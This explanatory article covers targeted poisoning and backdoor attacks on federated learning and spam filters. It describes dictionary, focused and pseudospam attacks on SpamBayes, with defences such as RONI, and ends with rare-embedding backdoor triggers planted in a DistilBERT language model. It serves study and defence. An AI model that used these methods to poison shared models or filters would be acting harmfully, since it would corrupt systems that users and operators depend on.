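# Targeted poisoning in federated learning: when a client trains the shared model for a purpose of its own

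## How federated learning works and what an attacker can want from it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners keep to themselves. These owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting change to a central server, which merges the changes into a new version for everyone. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Google, named the method and proposed it for phone keyboards and photo apps, whose data are private, bulky and self-labelling. For example, when a model predicts the next word, the word the user types is the correct answer.

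Because each client keeps its own data, the server has to take each contribution largely on trust. Most clients train the model for the shared task. A client that wants its own advertising to pass a shared spam filter can also train the model for that purpose, and its contribution will be a long list of numbers in the same form as the others.

### One round of training

A model of this kind consists of weights, often millions of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones. The server's copy of the model is called the global model. Training proceeds in rounds of four steps each.

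1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current global model, $w_t$.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own examples, usually in small batches and often for several passes.
3. The client subtracts the weights it received from the weights it now has. The difference is its update, $\Delta_k$, which it sends to the server.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the global model.

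In symbols, with $n_k$ for the number of examples on client $k$ and $n$ for the total among the selected clients:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

The rule the server uses to combine updates is called the aggregation rule, and this one is called federated averaging. In the original version, the clients return their whole retrained models and the server averages those, which gives the same result as averaging the updates.

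Averaging the weights of several networks does not obviously give a working network. McMahan and colleagues tried it with two models that classify handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random weights, but had a lower loss on the full training set than either original model when they had started from the same weights. Federated averaging always meets this condition because every client in a round starts from $w_t$.

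If all $K$ clients hold equally much data, the goal that they pursue together is the lowest average loss:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_k(w)$$

Here $F_k(w)$ is the average loss of the model $w$ on the examples of client $k$. (If clients hold unequal amounts of data, the shares $n_k/n$ replace $1/K$, where $n$ is now the total number of examples across all clients.) No client can compute this sum, because each has access only to its own $F_k$. One client's loss is also not a reliable guide to the overall loss. A phone's data reflect one person's habits, and McMahan and colleagues allow for local losses that approximate the overall loss arbitrarily badly. Honest updates therefore normally differ from one another.

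### What the server can see

In plain federated averaging, the server receives each client's update separately, so it can measure an update's size and compare it with the others. It can also rebuild the client's model by adding the update to the old global model, and then test the result. *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2024) bases a defence on this step. The server does not receive the examples the client trained on.

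Updates can still give private information away. McMahan and colleagues point out that for a simple model that works from word counts, the non-zero entries of an update can show which words the user typed. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that prevents this by letting the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing more about any single one. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes the main idea, which is that each pair of clients agrees on a random mask that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose that two clients have updates of 4 and 6 and agree on a mask of 17. The server receives 21 and −11, neither of which reveals an update by itself, and adds them to get 10, the sum of the original updates.

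The working protocol, by Bonawitz and colleagues, does this with whole numbers in modular arithmetic. Devices send less than twice as much data as they would without it, and the server can recover the sum even if a third of them drop out midway. According to *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), the server can then learn that one or more users in a group wrote a certain word, but not which users.

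The same protection also hides a malicious client's update. A server that has only the sum cannot reconstruct one client's model or compare its update with the others, and Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, regard tampered updates as even harder to counter for this reason. With or without this protection, the server can inspect the new global model. The attacker can too, since every selected client receives a full copy. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, therefore treats attackers who can only query a model, without reading its weights, as less relevant in federated learning.

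### The attacker's objective

The attacker in a targeted attack wants the shared model to succeed at its ordinary job, the main task. It adds one requirement: on certain inputs of its choosing, the model should give an answer of its choosing. Xu and colleagues write the two wishes as a sum, which in slightly simplified notation looks like this:

$$\min_w \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\;\ell(w;x,y)}_{\text{loss on ordinary data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x^*,y^*)\in D^*}\;\ell(w;x^*,y^*)}_{\text{loss on chosen inputs}}$$

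The set $D$ contains ordinary examples with their correct answers. The set $D^*$ contains the attacker's inputs $x^*$, each with the answer $y^*$ the attacker wants. The symbol $\ell$ stands for the loss on one example and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over a set.

The first term is an honest client's objective, unchanged. It keeps the model good at the main task, which the attacker needs because an operator who sees accuracy fall can discard the model, along with whatever the attacker put into it. The second term installs the unwanted behaviour. It treats the attacker's answers as correct, so ordinary training can reduce this term like any other loss. To make the sum small, the client has to find weights that do well on both terms, because a model that ignores $D^*$ scores badly on the second and one that gives the attacker's answer everywhere scores badly on the first.

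Such weights may be hard to find. If honest clients hold inputs like those in $D^*$ with the correct labels, their training works against the second term. Sun and colleagues add that the more varied the attacker's inputs are, the harder it is to fit them into a model of fixed size without damaging performance on the main task.

The attacker also minimises this sum only on its own device, and averaging then dilutes the result. Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data, and the attacker needs one particular weight to rise by 1.0. If the other nine clients leave that weight unchanged, the attacker sends +1.0, the server divides by ten, and the weight rises by 0.1. If each of the nine honest clients instead lowers it by 0.05, the net change is (1.0 − 0.45)/10, or 0.055. In the next round, the honest clients start from the slightly altered model, and their training may reverse even that increase.

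One tenth is a large share for a phone. Sun and colleagues give ten million devices or more as a realistic population, with 100 to 1,000 of them in a round, so a single phone has between a thousandth and a hundredth of the weight in the average, and only in the rare round that includes it. In a federation of hospitals or companies, by contrast, most members take part in every round. An attacker can make up for dilution by controlling more clients or by boosting, which means multiplying the malicious update so that the average does not cancel it.

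### Two measures of success

Since the objective has two terms, it takes two numbers to say how an attack went. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model answers correctly. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. With $G$ for the global model:

$$\text{main-task accuracy} = \Pr[G(x)=y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[G(x^*)=y^*]$$

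*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses definitions of this kind and adds a looser one, the misclassification rate, which counts any wrong answer on the targeted inputs. If the attacker wants the model to read a handwritten 7 as a 1 and the model reads it as a 4, the misclassification rate goes up but the attack success rate does not. For attacks that attach a mark to the input, *FLShield* leaves out test inputs whose true answer is already the one the attacker wants, because otherwise correct answers would count as successful attacks.

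Main-task accuracy and attack success rate can both be high at once. In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, while the attacker controlled a fifth of the clients and poisoned data equal to 1.25 per cent of the clean examples. In their illustration of the attack, a small mark in the corner of a picture makes the model classify a plane as a horse. Across ten combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of local passes, main-task accuracy was between 83 and 89 per cent and the attack success rate was between 86 and 97 per cent. Syros and colleagues chose these ten because accuracy was at least 80 per cent and attack success at least 85 per cent, so the results show that both can be high together, but not how often this happens.

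They count an attack as successful only if its success rate stays above a set threshold in every round where main-task accuracy is acceptable, which is itself defined by a threshold. This is stricter than requiring one good round, and it makes sense because the attacker does not normally decide at which round the operator stops training and deploys the model.

### Kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an official vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, first divides attacks by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training and changes the model. In evasion, which happens after training, the attacker doesn't change the model but alters an input until the model gets it wrong. For example, small changes to a stop sign can lead a vision system to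 classify it as a speed limit sign.

Poisoning attacks differ in how much of the model's behaviour the attacker wants to spoil. Untargeted poisoning, which NIST lists as availability poisoning, makes the model worse in general. A client might send arbitrary numbers in place of a real update, so that training settles on a poor model or never settles. Researchers often call such clients Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for components that may fail in any way. Vassilev and colleagues note that these attacks usually show up in standard performance measures, and that in federated learning the attacker tends to need control of a large percentage of the clients.

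Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a small set of inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged. The set can be a single image that the attacker wants the model to misclassify with high confidence, an example that *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) takes from Bhagoji and colleagues. It can also be a whole class, such as every handwritten 7.

A backdoor ties the unwanted behaviour to a feature of the input, called the trigger. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The model then classifies any green car with the mark as a bird, including cars first photographed after training. This makes a backdoor more practical than an attack on a fixed list of inputs, which the attacker has to know in advance.

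Vassilev and colleagues describe the trigger as something the attacker adds, so they say a backdoor requires control over test inputs. Writers on federated learning often use "trigger" more broadly. In the "semantic" backdoors that Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, the trigger is a naturally occurring feature, so no one has to modify the input. For example, the model classifies all green cars as birds.

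A backdoor with an added mark can look like evasion when it is used, because in both cases someone has altered a picture. But a mark that works only as a backdoor has no effect on a model whose training was clean, whereas evasion exploits errors that a model makes even when nobody has tampered with its training.

The attacker's method is separate from its goal. In data poisoning, the client tampers with its training examples and then runs the normal training program on them. *No Vandalism* (2024) gives the example of flipped labels, which could mean labeling photographs of cats as "dog". In model poisoning, the client tampers with the update itself, for instance by changing weights directly. Vassilev and colleagues make clear that model poisoning can serve any of the goals, although NIST's list puts it next to targeted and backdoor poisoning as though it were another goal.

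Poisoned data always alter the update, so data poisoning is in effect a special case of model poisoning. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* conjectures, but does not prove, that it is also a weaker form. However, more clients may be able to attempt data poisoning, since it requires influence over what a device records but no control over the training software.

Some attacks are hard to classify as targeted or untargeted. If every test input contains the feature an attacker targets, the attack is effectively untargeted on that test. An untargeted attack that spares a few favoured clients also starts to resemble a targeted one.

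The terms also vary. Sun and colleagues write of "targeted attacks (often referred to as backdoor attacks)", and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* also equates the two, as does *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024), a thesis on search ranking. Vassilev and colleagues treat them as distinct, as do Kabir and colleagues. In the literature on evasion, "targeted" means that the attacker wants one specific wrong answer rather than any error. Syros and colleagues use "targeted backdoor" for a trigger that works only on inputs from one class, so that it makes the model classify a plane as a horse but does not affect how it classifies a ship.

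## A spam filter that learns from the mail it receives

Years before federated learning had a name, researchers studying a spam filter had worked out what different attackers might want from a learning system. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that Postini, a company that sold mail filtering, had already warned about spammers who pad their messages with innocent words. Some of the padded spam would get through, and when users marked it as spam, the filter would learn to treat the innocent words as signs of spam and start to block legitimate mail.

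Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested attacks on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). In their setting, one organisation collects all its users' mail, trains a single filter on it, and retrains the filter at intervals, such as every week. The training is therefore centralised rather than federated, but an outsider can still add to the training data by sending mail.

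### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each message, headers included, into words and word-like pieces, and keeps a score for each word. The score starts from how common the word $w$ is in the two kinds of training mail:

$$P(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

$N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of each that contain the word $w$. A word's score is 1 if it occurs only in spam, 0 if it occurs only in legitimate mail, and 0.5 if it is equally common in both.

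A single message can decide this score when the word is rare. SpamBayes therefore pulls it towards a neutral value $x$, with a strength $s$ that matters less as the number of training messages containing the word, $N(w)$, grows:

$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + N(w)\,P(w)}{s + N(w)}$$

With the default values $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, a word that has appeared in one spam message and nowhere else gets 0.75 instead of 1.

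To classify a new message $E$, SpamBayes uses at most 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the scores by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent tests:

$$S(E) = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w \log f(w)\Big), \qquad H(E) = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w \log\big(1-f(w)\big)\Big)$$

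$$I(E) = \frac{1 + S(E) - H(E)}{2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words used, and $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom. $S$ is close to 1 when the words have high scores, and $H$ is close to 1 when they have low ones. The result $I$ lies between 0 and 1. SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if $I$ is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. If a message has strong evidence on both sides, $I$ is near 0.5. Nelson and colleagues treat "unsure" on a legitimate message as nearly as bad as "spam", because the user has to go looking for the message either way.

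Nelson's (2010) dissertation *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, which extends the study, traces the filter's weakness to two assumptions. SpamBayes estimates each word's score separately from all others, and only the words present in a message affect its label. Together, these assumptions make the scores of rare words depend on very few messages.

For example, in a mailbox with 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, a company name that occurs in ten legitimate messages and no spam has a score of 0.05. If an attacker sends 101 messages containing the name and the organisation trains on them as spam, the score rises to 0.90. Under the same attack, the score of a common word, found in 2,000 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages, rises only from 0.20 to 0.23.

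### Three attackers with different aims

Nelson and colleagues assume a limited attacker, who can write any message body but cannot choose the headers. They also assume that the organisation always trains on the attacker's messages as spam. The second assumption is realistic because the messages are unsolicited mail from strangers. Since the spam label is correct, careful labelling does not protect the filter.

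Within these limits, the attacker chooses a message $a$ that will push up the spam score of legitimate mail still to come:

$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p}\big[\,I_a(m)\,\big]$$

$I_a(m)$ is the score of a future message $m$ once the filter has trained on $a$. The distribution $p$ gives the probability that each word will appear in that message, so it expresses what the attacker knows. Raising the score of one word leaves the scores of other words almost unchanged, and a higher word score generally raises the message score. The attacker therefore does best to include every word that might appear. (Strictly, this holds for a slightly simplified version of the problem, because SpamBayes uses only the most extreme words of a message.)

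An attacker with something to sell may want to make the filter useless, so that people switch it off and see all their spam. The attacker needs to know only the victims' language. Without more information, it must treat every word as equally likely to appear in their mail, so the best attack message contains every word. Nelson and colleagues approximate this message with a dictionary, so they call it the dictionary attack.

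They tested the attack on mailboxes sampled from a public collection of 92,189 messages, built around the email of the energy company Enron. In the dissertation's results, adding 101 attack messages to 10,000 ordinary ones, or about 1 per cent, made SpamBayes mislabel 18 per cent of legitimate mail when the attacker used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Using the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a system of online discussion groups, raised this to 37 per cent, because they include slang and misspellings that also appear in real mail. A simulated attack with every possible word made the filter mislabel 96 per cent of legitimate mail.

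Dictionary messages that make up 1 per cent of the mail account for a much larger share of its text. At 2 per cent, they held seven times as many words as the whole original mailbox. Nelson argues that limiting message size would only reduce exposure to the attack somewhat, while losing useful training mail.

A company bidding for a contract has a narrower aim, which is to keep the buyer from seeing a rival's offer. The attacker needs to guess only some of the words in that message, such as the names of the rival's products and staff. Nelson and colleagues call this the focused attack. When they added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30 per cent of the words changed the label of 60 per cent of the targets. Those 300 messages are about 6 per cent of the mailbox; the paper gives 16 per cent, which does not fit these counts. With 100 attack messages and half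 the words guessed, the attack succeeded 32 per cent of the time.

The dissertation reports a much stronger effect. When the attacker knew half the target's words and controlled 1 per cent of a 10,000-message mailbox, SpamBayes mislabelled the target over 90 per cent of the time. Nelson gives two differences in the set-up. The attacker knew a fixed share of each message's words instead of guessing each word with a fixed probability, and every target had more than 100 words. He considers the newer figures more accurate, but they cover only longer messages.

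Another attacker wants its own spam delivered. *Misleading Learners* (Nelson et al., 2009) added this case, which the dissertation calls the pseudospam attack. The attack drops the assumption about labels. The attacker sends training messages that read like ordinary correspondence but have headers like those of its later spam. Some users let these messages count as legitimate, so SpamBayes learns to associate the headers with legitimate mail.

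Without an attack, SpamBayes mislabelled about 10 per cent of the attacker's spam, counting "unsure" as a mistake. Nelson found that this figure rose above 80 per cent when the attacker controlled 1 per cent of the training set, and came close to 90 per cent with somewhat more control, though still under 10 per cent of the set. He admits that this attack has a weaker motivation than the other two, since it depends on users accepting the messages. In a separate test, users marked the messages as spam. Errors on ordinary spam then rose to nearly 15 per cent, but that does not get the attacker's own campaign delivered.

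### What an overall error rate would reveal

A test on held-back mail exposes the dictionary attack because the attack spoils the filter for everyone, but the overall figure understates the harm, as Nelson's results from smaller mailboxes show. These held about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and the attacker controlled 1 per cent. The last column of the table averages the other two, which gives the share of all mail labelled correctly when half of it is spam.

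| Training mail | Legitimate mail labelled correctly | Spam labelled correctly | All mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 80% | 88.5% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 98% | 82% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 99% | 73% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 100% | 52% |

The attack with the English dictionary lowers overall accuracy by only 6.5 points, even though the filter misclassifies a third of legitimate mail. The attack raises the spam scores of nearly all words, so the filter also catches more spam, which offsets much of the loss on legitimate mail. An operator who measured errors on legitimate mail separately would see the problem at once.

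The focused attack would barely register in either measure. It targets a single message that has not yet arrived, so the test set does not contain that message, and words that are not in the attack messages keep roughly the same scores. (Their scores fall slightly, because each attack message raises the total spam count but not the count of spam containing those words.) The pseudospam attack also does little to other mail. Nelson found that SpamBayes still classified other people's spam correctly, since that spam did not generally share the attacker's headers. A test set would reveal the pseudospam attack only if it included spam from the attacker.

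### Integrity, availability and specificity

The three attacks fit a scheme that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues began to develop in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), before the SpamBayes experiments, and set out in full in *The security of machine learning* (2010). The scheme sorts attacks along three independent axes, which gives eight classes.

One line concerns influence. Causative attacks are what the previous section called poisoning, and exploratory attacks are, broadly, evasion.

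Attacks also differ in the kind of harm they cause. An integrity attack produces false negatives, letting through something harmful, such as spam, while an availability attack produces false positives, blocking something the user wants, such as a legitimate message.

The last line concerns specificity, which is whether an attack is aimed at one particular input (targeted) or a broad class of inputs (indiscriminate). Barreno and colleagues add that specificity is a spectrum. For example, a spammer might need to get one exact message through, or might be content if any of several versions does.

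All three attacks on SpamBayes are causative. The dictionary attack is an indiscriminate attack on availability. The focused and pseudospam attacks are both targeted poisoning, but the focused attack harms availability by blocking mail, while the pseudospam attack harms integrity by letting spam through. The pseudospam attack also comes close to a backdoor with the headers as the trigger, because the filter misjudges spam that carries them and handles other spam normally.

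"Availability" has since changed its meaning. Barreno and colleagues use the word only for the direction of the error, so an attack on availability can concern a single email. NIST uses "availability poisoning" to mean untargeted attacks, which includes the dictionary attack but not the focused one.

### Rejecting messages that harm the filter

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures how each new message would affect the filter before the organisation trains on it. Barreno and colleagues describe the fuller version, which works as follows.

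1. Take several small training sets from mail already collected, each with a separate set of labelled messages for testing.
2. Train one filter on each small set as it stands, and another on the same set plus the new message.
3. Compare how many test messages the two filters label correctly, separately for spam and legitimate mail.
4. Average the change over the sets, and discard the new message if the average loss is unusually large.

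The defence puts 50 known messages through the same procedure. It treats a message as unusual if its effect is more than three standard deviations below their median effect.

RONI caught every dictionary message in the tests. Each lay more than five standard deviations from the median, so the result did not depend on the exact limit. With no attack, the defence wrongly discarded 2.8 per cent of legitimate messages and 3.1 per cent of spam. The resulting filter classified 95 per cent of legitimate mail correctly instead of 97, and 87 per cent of spam instead of 80.

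It was far less effective against the focused attack. Barreno and colleagues ran 35 such attacks, with the attacker again controlling 1 per cent of the training mail, and recorded how often SpamBayes still labelled the target as legitimate.

| Share of the target's words known | Target labelled legitimate, no defence | Target labelled legitimate, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
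| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

This is probably because RONI detects only harm to messages in its test sets. A dictionary message raises the scores of so many words that it is bound to affect some test messages. The focused attack harms one future message, which may have little in common with the test mail. RONI removed 7 per cent of the attack messages when the attacker knew only a tenth of the target's words. When the attacker knew them all, the attack messages overlapped more with other mail and RONI removed 25 per cent, still too few to protect most targets.

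Barreno and colleagues report that the defence, in their unoptimised version, also made training about a hundred times slower. It could delay the filter's response to a new kind of spam too, since messages unlike any seen before may look harmful when they are merely new.

Nelson and colleagues tested another defence, which adjusts the two cut-off points and leaves the training mail unchanged. An attack that raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail may still leave spam scoring higher, so new cut-offs could separate the two. The organisation trains a filter on half of its mail, scores the other half, and uses those scores to set the cut-offs. With this defence, SpamBayes no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam under the dictionary attack. But it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1 per cent of the mailbox, so users would still have had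 to sort it by hand.

### Attempts on real filters

The experiments show what an attacker could do to a mailbox assembled in a laboratory, but there is less evidence from working filters. Nelson prints four messages that colleagues received between 2006 and 2010, which were full of unrelated words and had no sales pitch. He thinks they may have been dictionary or focused attacks, but he did not see enough of them to poison a large commercial filter.

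Gmail's users can report that a message in the spam folder is not spam, which lets spammers influence labels directly. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), an overview that draws on his work at Google, Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as legitimate. He counts at least four malicious large-scale attempts to shift Gmail's classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. In the scheme of Barreno and colleagues, these are causative attacks on integrity. They also make the pseudospam attack's assumption about labels look less far-fetched than it did in 2010, because the attackers didn't have to trick honest users into approving their mail. Bursztein does not say whether any of the attempts changed what the filter let through.

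He recommends limiting how much of the training data a small group of users or network addresses can supply, and comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic before relying on it. He also recommends keeping a curated set of attacks and normal messages that every new classifier has to handle correctly. This last check resembles RONI's use of test sets, but it tests the finished classifier instead of each message. Like RONI, it can detect only damage to the kinds of mail in the set.

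Bursztein also describes the opposite attack, in which people file false complaints to get legitimate content blocked, and mentions competition and revenge as motives. Their aim is close to that of the focused attack, but they use a complaint button.

Other research concerns filters that have already been trained. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) built six deep-learning filters and attacked them with altered characters, words and sentences, and with whole paragraphs written by AI. They used three collections of real mail and assumed an attacker who can submit messages and see the filter's output but cannot inspect the model. These attacks are exploratory, meaning that they change the message but not the filter.

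Hotoğlu and colleagues cite an earlier attack of this kind, DeepWordBug, which cut a classifier's accuracy on Enron spam data from 99 to 40 per cent by making small changes to characters. The spammer has to alter every message, however, whereas after a successful pseudospam attack, new spam with the right headers gets through without further disguise.

Their review of earlier work also covers poisoning, including a defence that looks for outliers in the training data of simple linear classifiers. Attack examples designed for maximum damage differed noticeably from real data, but the defence had trouble finding examples that were merely mislabelled, which looked much more like real data.

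### From mail to model updates

Unlike the sender of an email, a client in a federated system controls the labels of its training examples and all of their content, including the headers. The doubtful step in the pseudospam attack was getting spam into the training set labeled as legitimate mail, which a malicious client can do with no effort.

Each email can raise a word's count by at most one, so an attacker who wants a larger effect has to send more mail. A federated client can instead scale up a single update, unless the server limits the update's size.

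The operator of a federated server has less to inspect than an organisation that runs SpamBayes, which holds every training message and can test the effect of each. The server receives at most one update per client in each round, and each update combines the effects of all the client's examples. When the server can see individual updates, it can still apply RONI's basic idea to them, but a narrow attack may again leave the test results unchanged.

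SpamBayes is easier to attack than a neural network in one respect. Because it scores words separately, the focused attacker's objective needs no term for accuracy on other mail. A client attacking a neural network does need such a term, because the network uses the same weights for many inputs and a change that blocks one kind of message can make it misclassify others.

The effect of an attack may also fade sooner in federated learning, because later updates from honest clients can gradually undo it. In SpamBayes, attack messages affect the word scores for as long as the organisation keeps them in its training set.

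## Spam, phishing and intrusion filters trained by many clients

A spam filter needs examples of both spam and legitimate mail, and legitimate mail is much harder to collect. For *SpamDam*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gathered 76,577 spam text messages from screenshots that recipients had posted on Twitter and Weibo. Few people post their ordinary messages, so the researchers took all 7,717 legitimate examples from two older public collections. When they tested the resulting filter on a set that included many ordinary tweets, it labelled 71 per cent of legitimate messages as spam.

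Federated learning could supply the missing examples, because each phone can train the filter on its user's private messages without uploading them. Dogan, Buyuktanir and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an Effective Federated Learning-Based Defense System Against Phishing Attacks*, apply the same idea to phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords or card details. In their design, each phone trains the detector on the source code of the pages its user visits. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, give another reason to use federated learning. Household devices such as cameras and smart plugs send so little traffic that one home would need a long time to train an accurate model alone.

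Splitting the training data among clients seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. The text-message filter of Li and colleagues classified 98.9 per cent of test messages correctly after central training. Its accuracy was 98.3 to 98.7 per cent when 200 simulated phones held the data and 20 of them trained in each round, and 98.8 to 98.9 per cent when 20 simulated security companies all trained in every round. However, about 91 per cent of the test messages were spam, so a filter that labelled every message as spam would have been about 91 per cent accurate.

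### Two objectives for one filter

An honest client $k$ minimises its average loss $F_k$, as in any federated system. Here its examples are a set $D_k$ of messages $m$ with labels $y$:

$$F_k(w) = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(m,y)\in D_k} \ell(w;\,m,\,y)$$

The attacker also wants spam with a certain feature $t$ to count as legitimate. The feature might be a word, a phrase or a link. The attacker has a set $S$ of spam messages, adds the feature to each, and minimises

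$$F_a(w) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} \ell(w;\; s\oplus t,\; \text{legitimate})$$

Here $s\oplus t$ is the message $s$ with the feature added, and $\lambda$ is the weight the attacker gives this goal relative to ordinary accuracy. The first term, $F_a$, is the honest objective on the attacker's own ordinary mail.

The two objectives conflict only over spam that contains $t$. If no honest clients have mail containing $t$, the attacker's change does not affect their loss, so their training does not counteract it.

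### A rare word and a common word

The following toy example uses invented numbers. A linear filter gives each word a weight and marks a message as spam if the weights of its words add up to a positive total. Ten clients with equal amounts of data train the filter together, and all ten take part in every round.

For a filter of this kind with the usual loss function, one training message changes the weight $w_j$ of word $j$ in proportion to

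$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = (p-y)\,x_j$$

where $p$ is the filter's estimate of the probability that the message is spam, $y$ is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, and $x_j$ is 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not. A word that never occurs in a client's mail always has $x_j = 0$, so that client's training leaves its weight alone.

Suppose a certain word never occurs in honest mail and starts with a weight of 0. The attacker trains normally on everything else but lowers this weight by 8 each round. The nine honest clients send a change of 0 for it, so the average lowers the weight by 0.8. After six rounds, the weight is −4.8. A spam message that scores +4 without the word then scores −0.8 with it, and the filter lets it through. Mail without the word scores as before.

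Now suppose that the attacker tries this with a common word, which occurs equally often in spam and legitimate mail and so has a correct weight of 0. Honest clients have plenty of messages with the word. Let the local training of each move the weight halfway back to 0. If the weight at the start of a round is $v$, the new weight is

$$v + \frac{9\times(-v/2) - 8}{10} = 0.55\,v - 0.8$$

| Round | Rare word: weight | Spam with the rare word: score | Common word: weight | Spam with the common word: score |
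|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +4.0 | 0 | +4.0 |
| 1 | −0.8 | +3.2 | −0.80 | +3.2 |
| 2 | −1.6 | +2.4 | −1.24 | +2.8 |
| 4 | −3.2 | +0.8 | −1.62 | +2.4 |
| 6 | −4.8 | −0.8 | −1.73 | +2.3 |

The common word's weight never falls below about −1.78, because at that point the honest clients cancel all of the attacker's change. The message stays in the spam folder however long the attack lasts. If the attacker leaves after six rounds, the common word's weight halves in each later round, while the rare word's weight stays at −4.8.

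The rare word keeps this advantage only while it stays rare. Once the attacker's campaign begins, some recipients will mark the messages as spam, and training on their devices will then push the word's weight back up. Many training programs also shrink all weights slightly at each step, which would slowly weaken the attack even without new examples.

A filter can also ignore rare words. Dogan and colleagues discard every word that occurs fewer than 60 times in their data, which removes 98 per cent of almost 20 million distinct words. A discarded word has no weight for an attacker to change. But they counted the words before dividing the data among the clients, and a server that never sees the data would need another way to count them. In a system with thousands of clients, a word with 60 occurrences would also be missing from most clients' data.

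### Rare trigger words in a neural network

Many neural language models have a part that behaves similarly to a filter that adds up one weight per word. They first look up each word, or piece of a word, in a table that has a row for each one. The row is a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on ordinary text barely changes the row for a very rare word. The rest of the network uses the same weights for all words.

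Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, used these embedding rows for a backdoor. Their malicious client trains on the main task like any other client, then adjusts only the rows of a few rare strings of letters, which serve as the trigger. They tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on sorting newsgroup posts into twenty topics and on telling positive from negative film reviews. Neither task is spam filtering, but one of their motivating examples is a news recommender that pushes unwanted content to users if it contains the trigger.

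Ten of the 100 clients trained in each round. The attacker made up 1 per cent of clients in the newsgroup task and 0.5 per cent in the review task. Yoo and Kwak simulated these shares by having a malicious client take part at the corresponding intervals, which gives about five malicious updates in each task, over 50 rounds in the first and 100 in the second. The attack success rates below are from the final round. A lower α means the mix of labels differs more from client to client.

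| Task | α | Basic attack | With gradient ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup topics | 1 | 91.3% | 98.4% |
| Newsgroup topics | 5 | 89.6% | 92.4% |
| Newsgroup topics | 10 | 77.2% | 86.9% |
| Film reviews | 5 | 92.8% | 98.2% |
| Film reviews | 10 | 98.2% | 99.1% |

Accuracy on text without the trigger was almost the same as in runs with no attack. When the attacker changed the whole embedding table instead, main-task accuracy fell significantly and the backdoor worked less well. The attack did best when confined to weights that honest clients barely use, which supports the explanation in the toy example.

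Unlike in the toy filter, the trigger in the network can lose its effect between the attacker's rounds. The rows for the trigger do not change, but honest training changes the rest of the network, which may then respond to those rows differently. Gradient ensembling is meant to limit this loss by making the trigger effective in several recent versions of the global model at once, in the hope that it will also work in the next ones.

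The server's momentum of 0.9 probably also helped the attacker. With this setting, each round's change to the model includes nine tenths of the previous round's change. If honest clients don't change a row, a single malicious change to it keeps adding up over later rounds, eventually to ten times its first effect. This offsets the division by ten in the average. The same attack might be weaker on a server that uses plain federated averaging.

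Yoo and Kwak also simulated an attacker who controlled only 0.1 per cent of the clients and would therefore take part about twice in 200 rounds. The success rate on film reviews was still above 90 per cent. Classifying newsgroup topics is harder, and the attacker needed about 0.3 per cent of the clients for adequate results.

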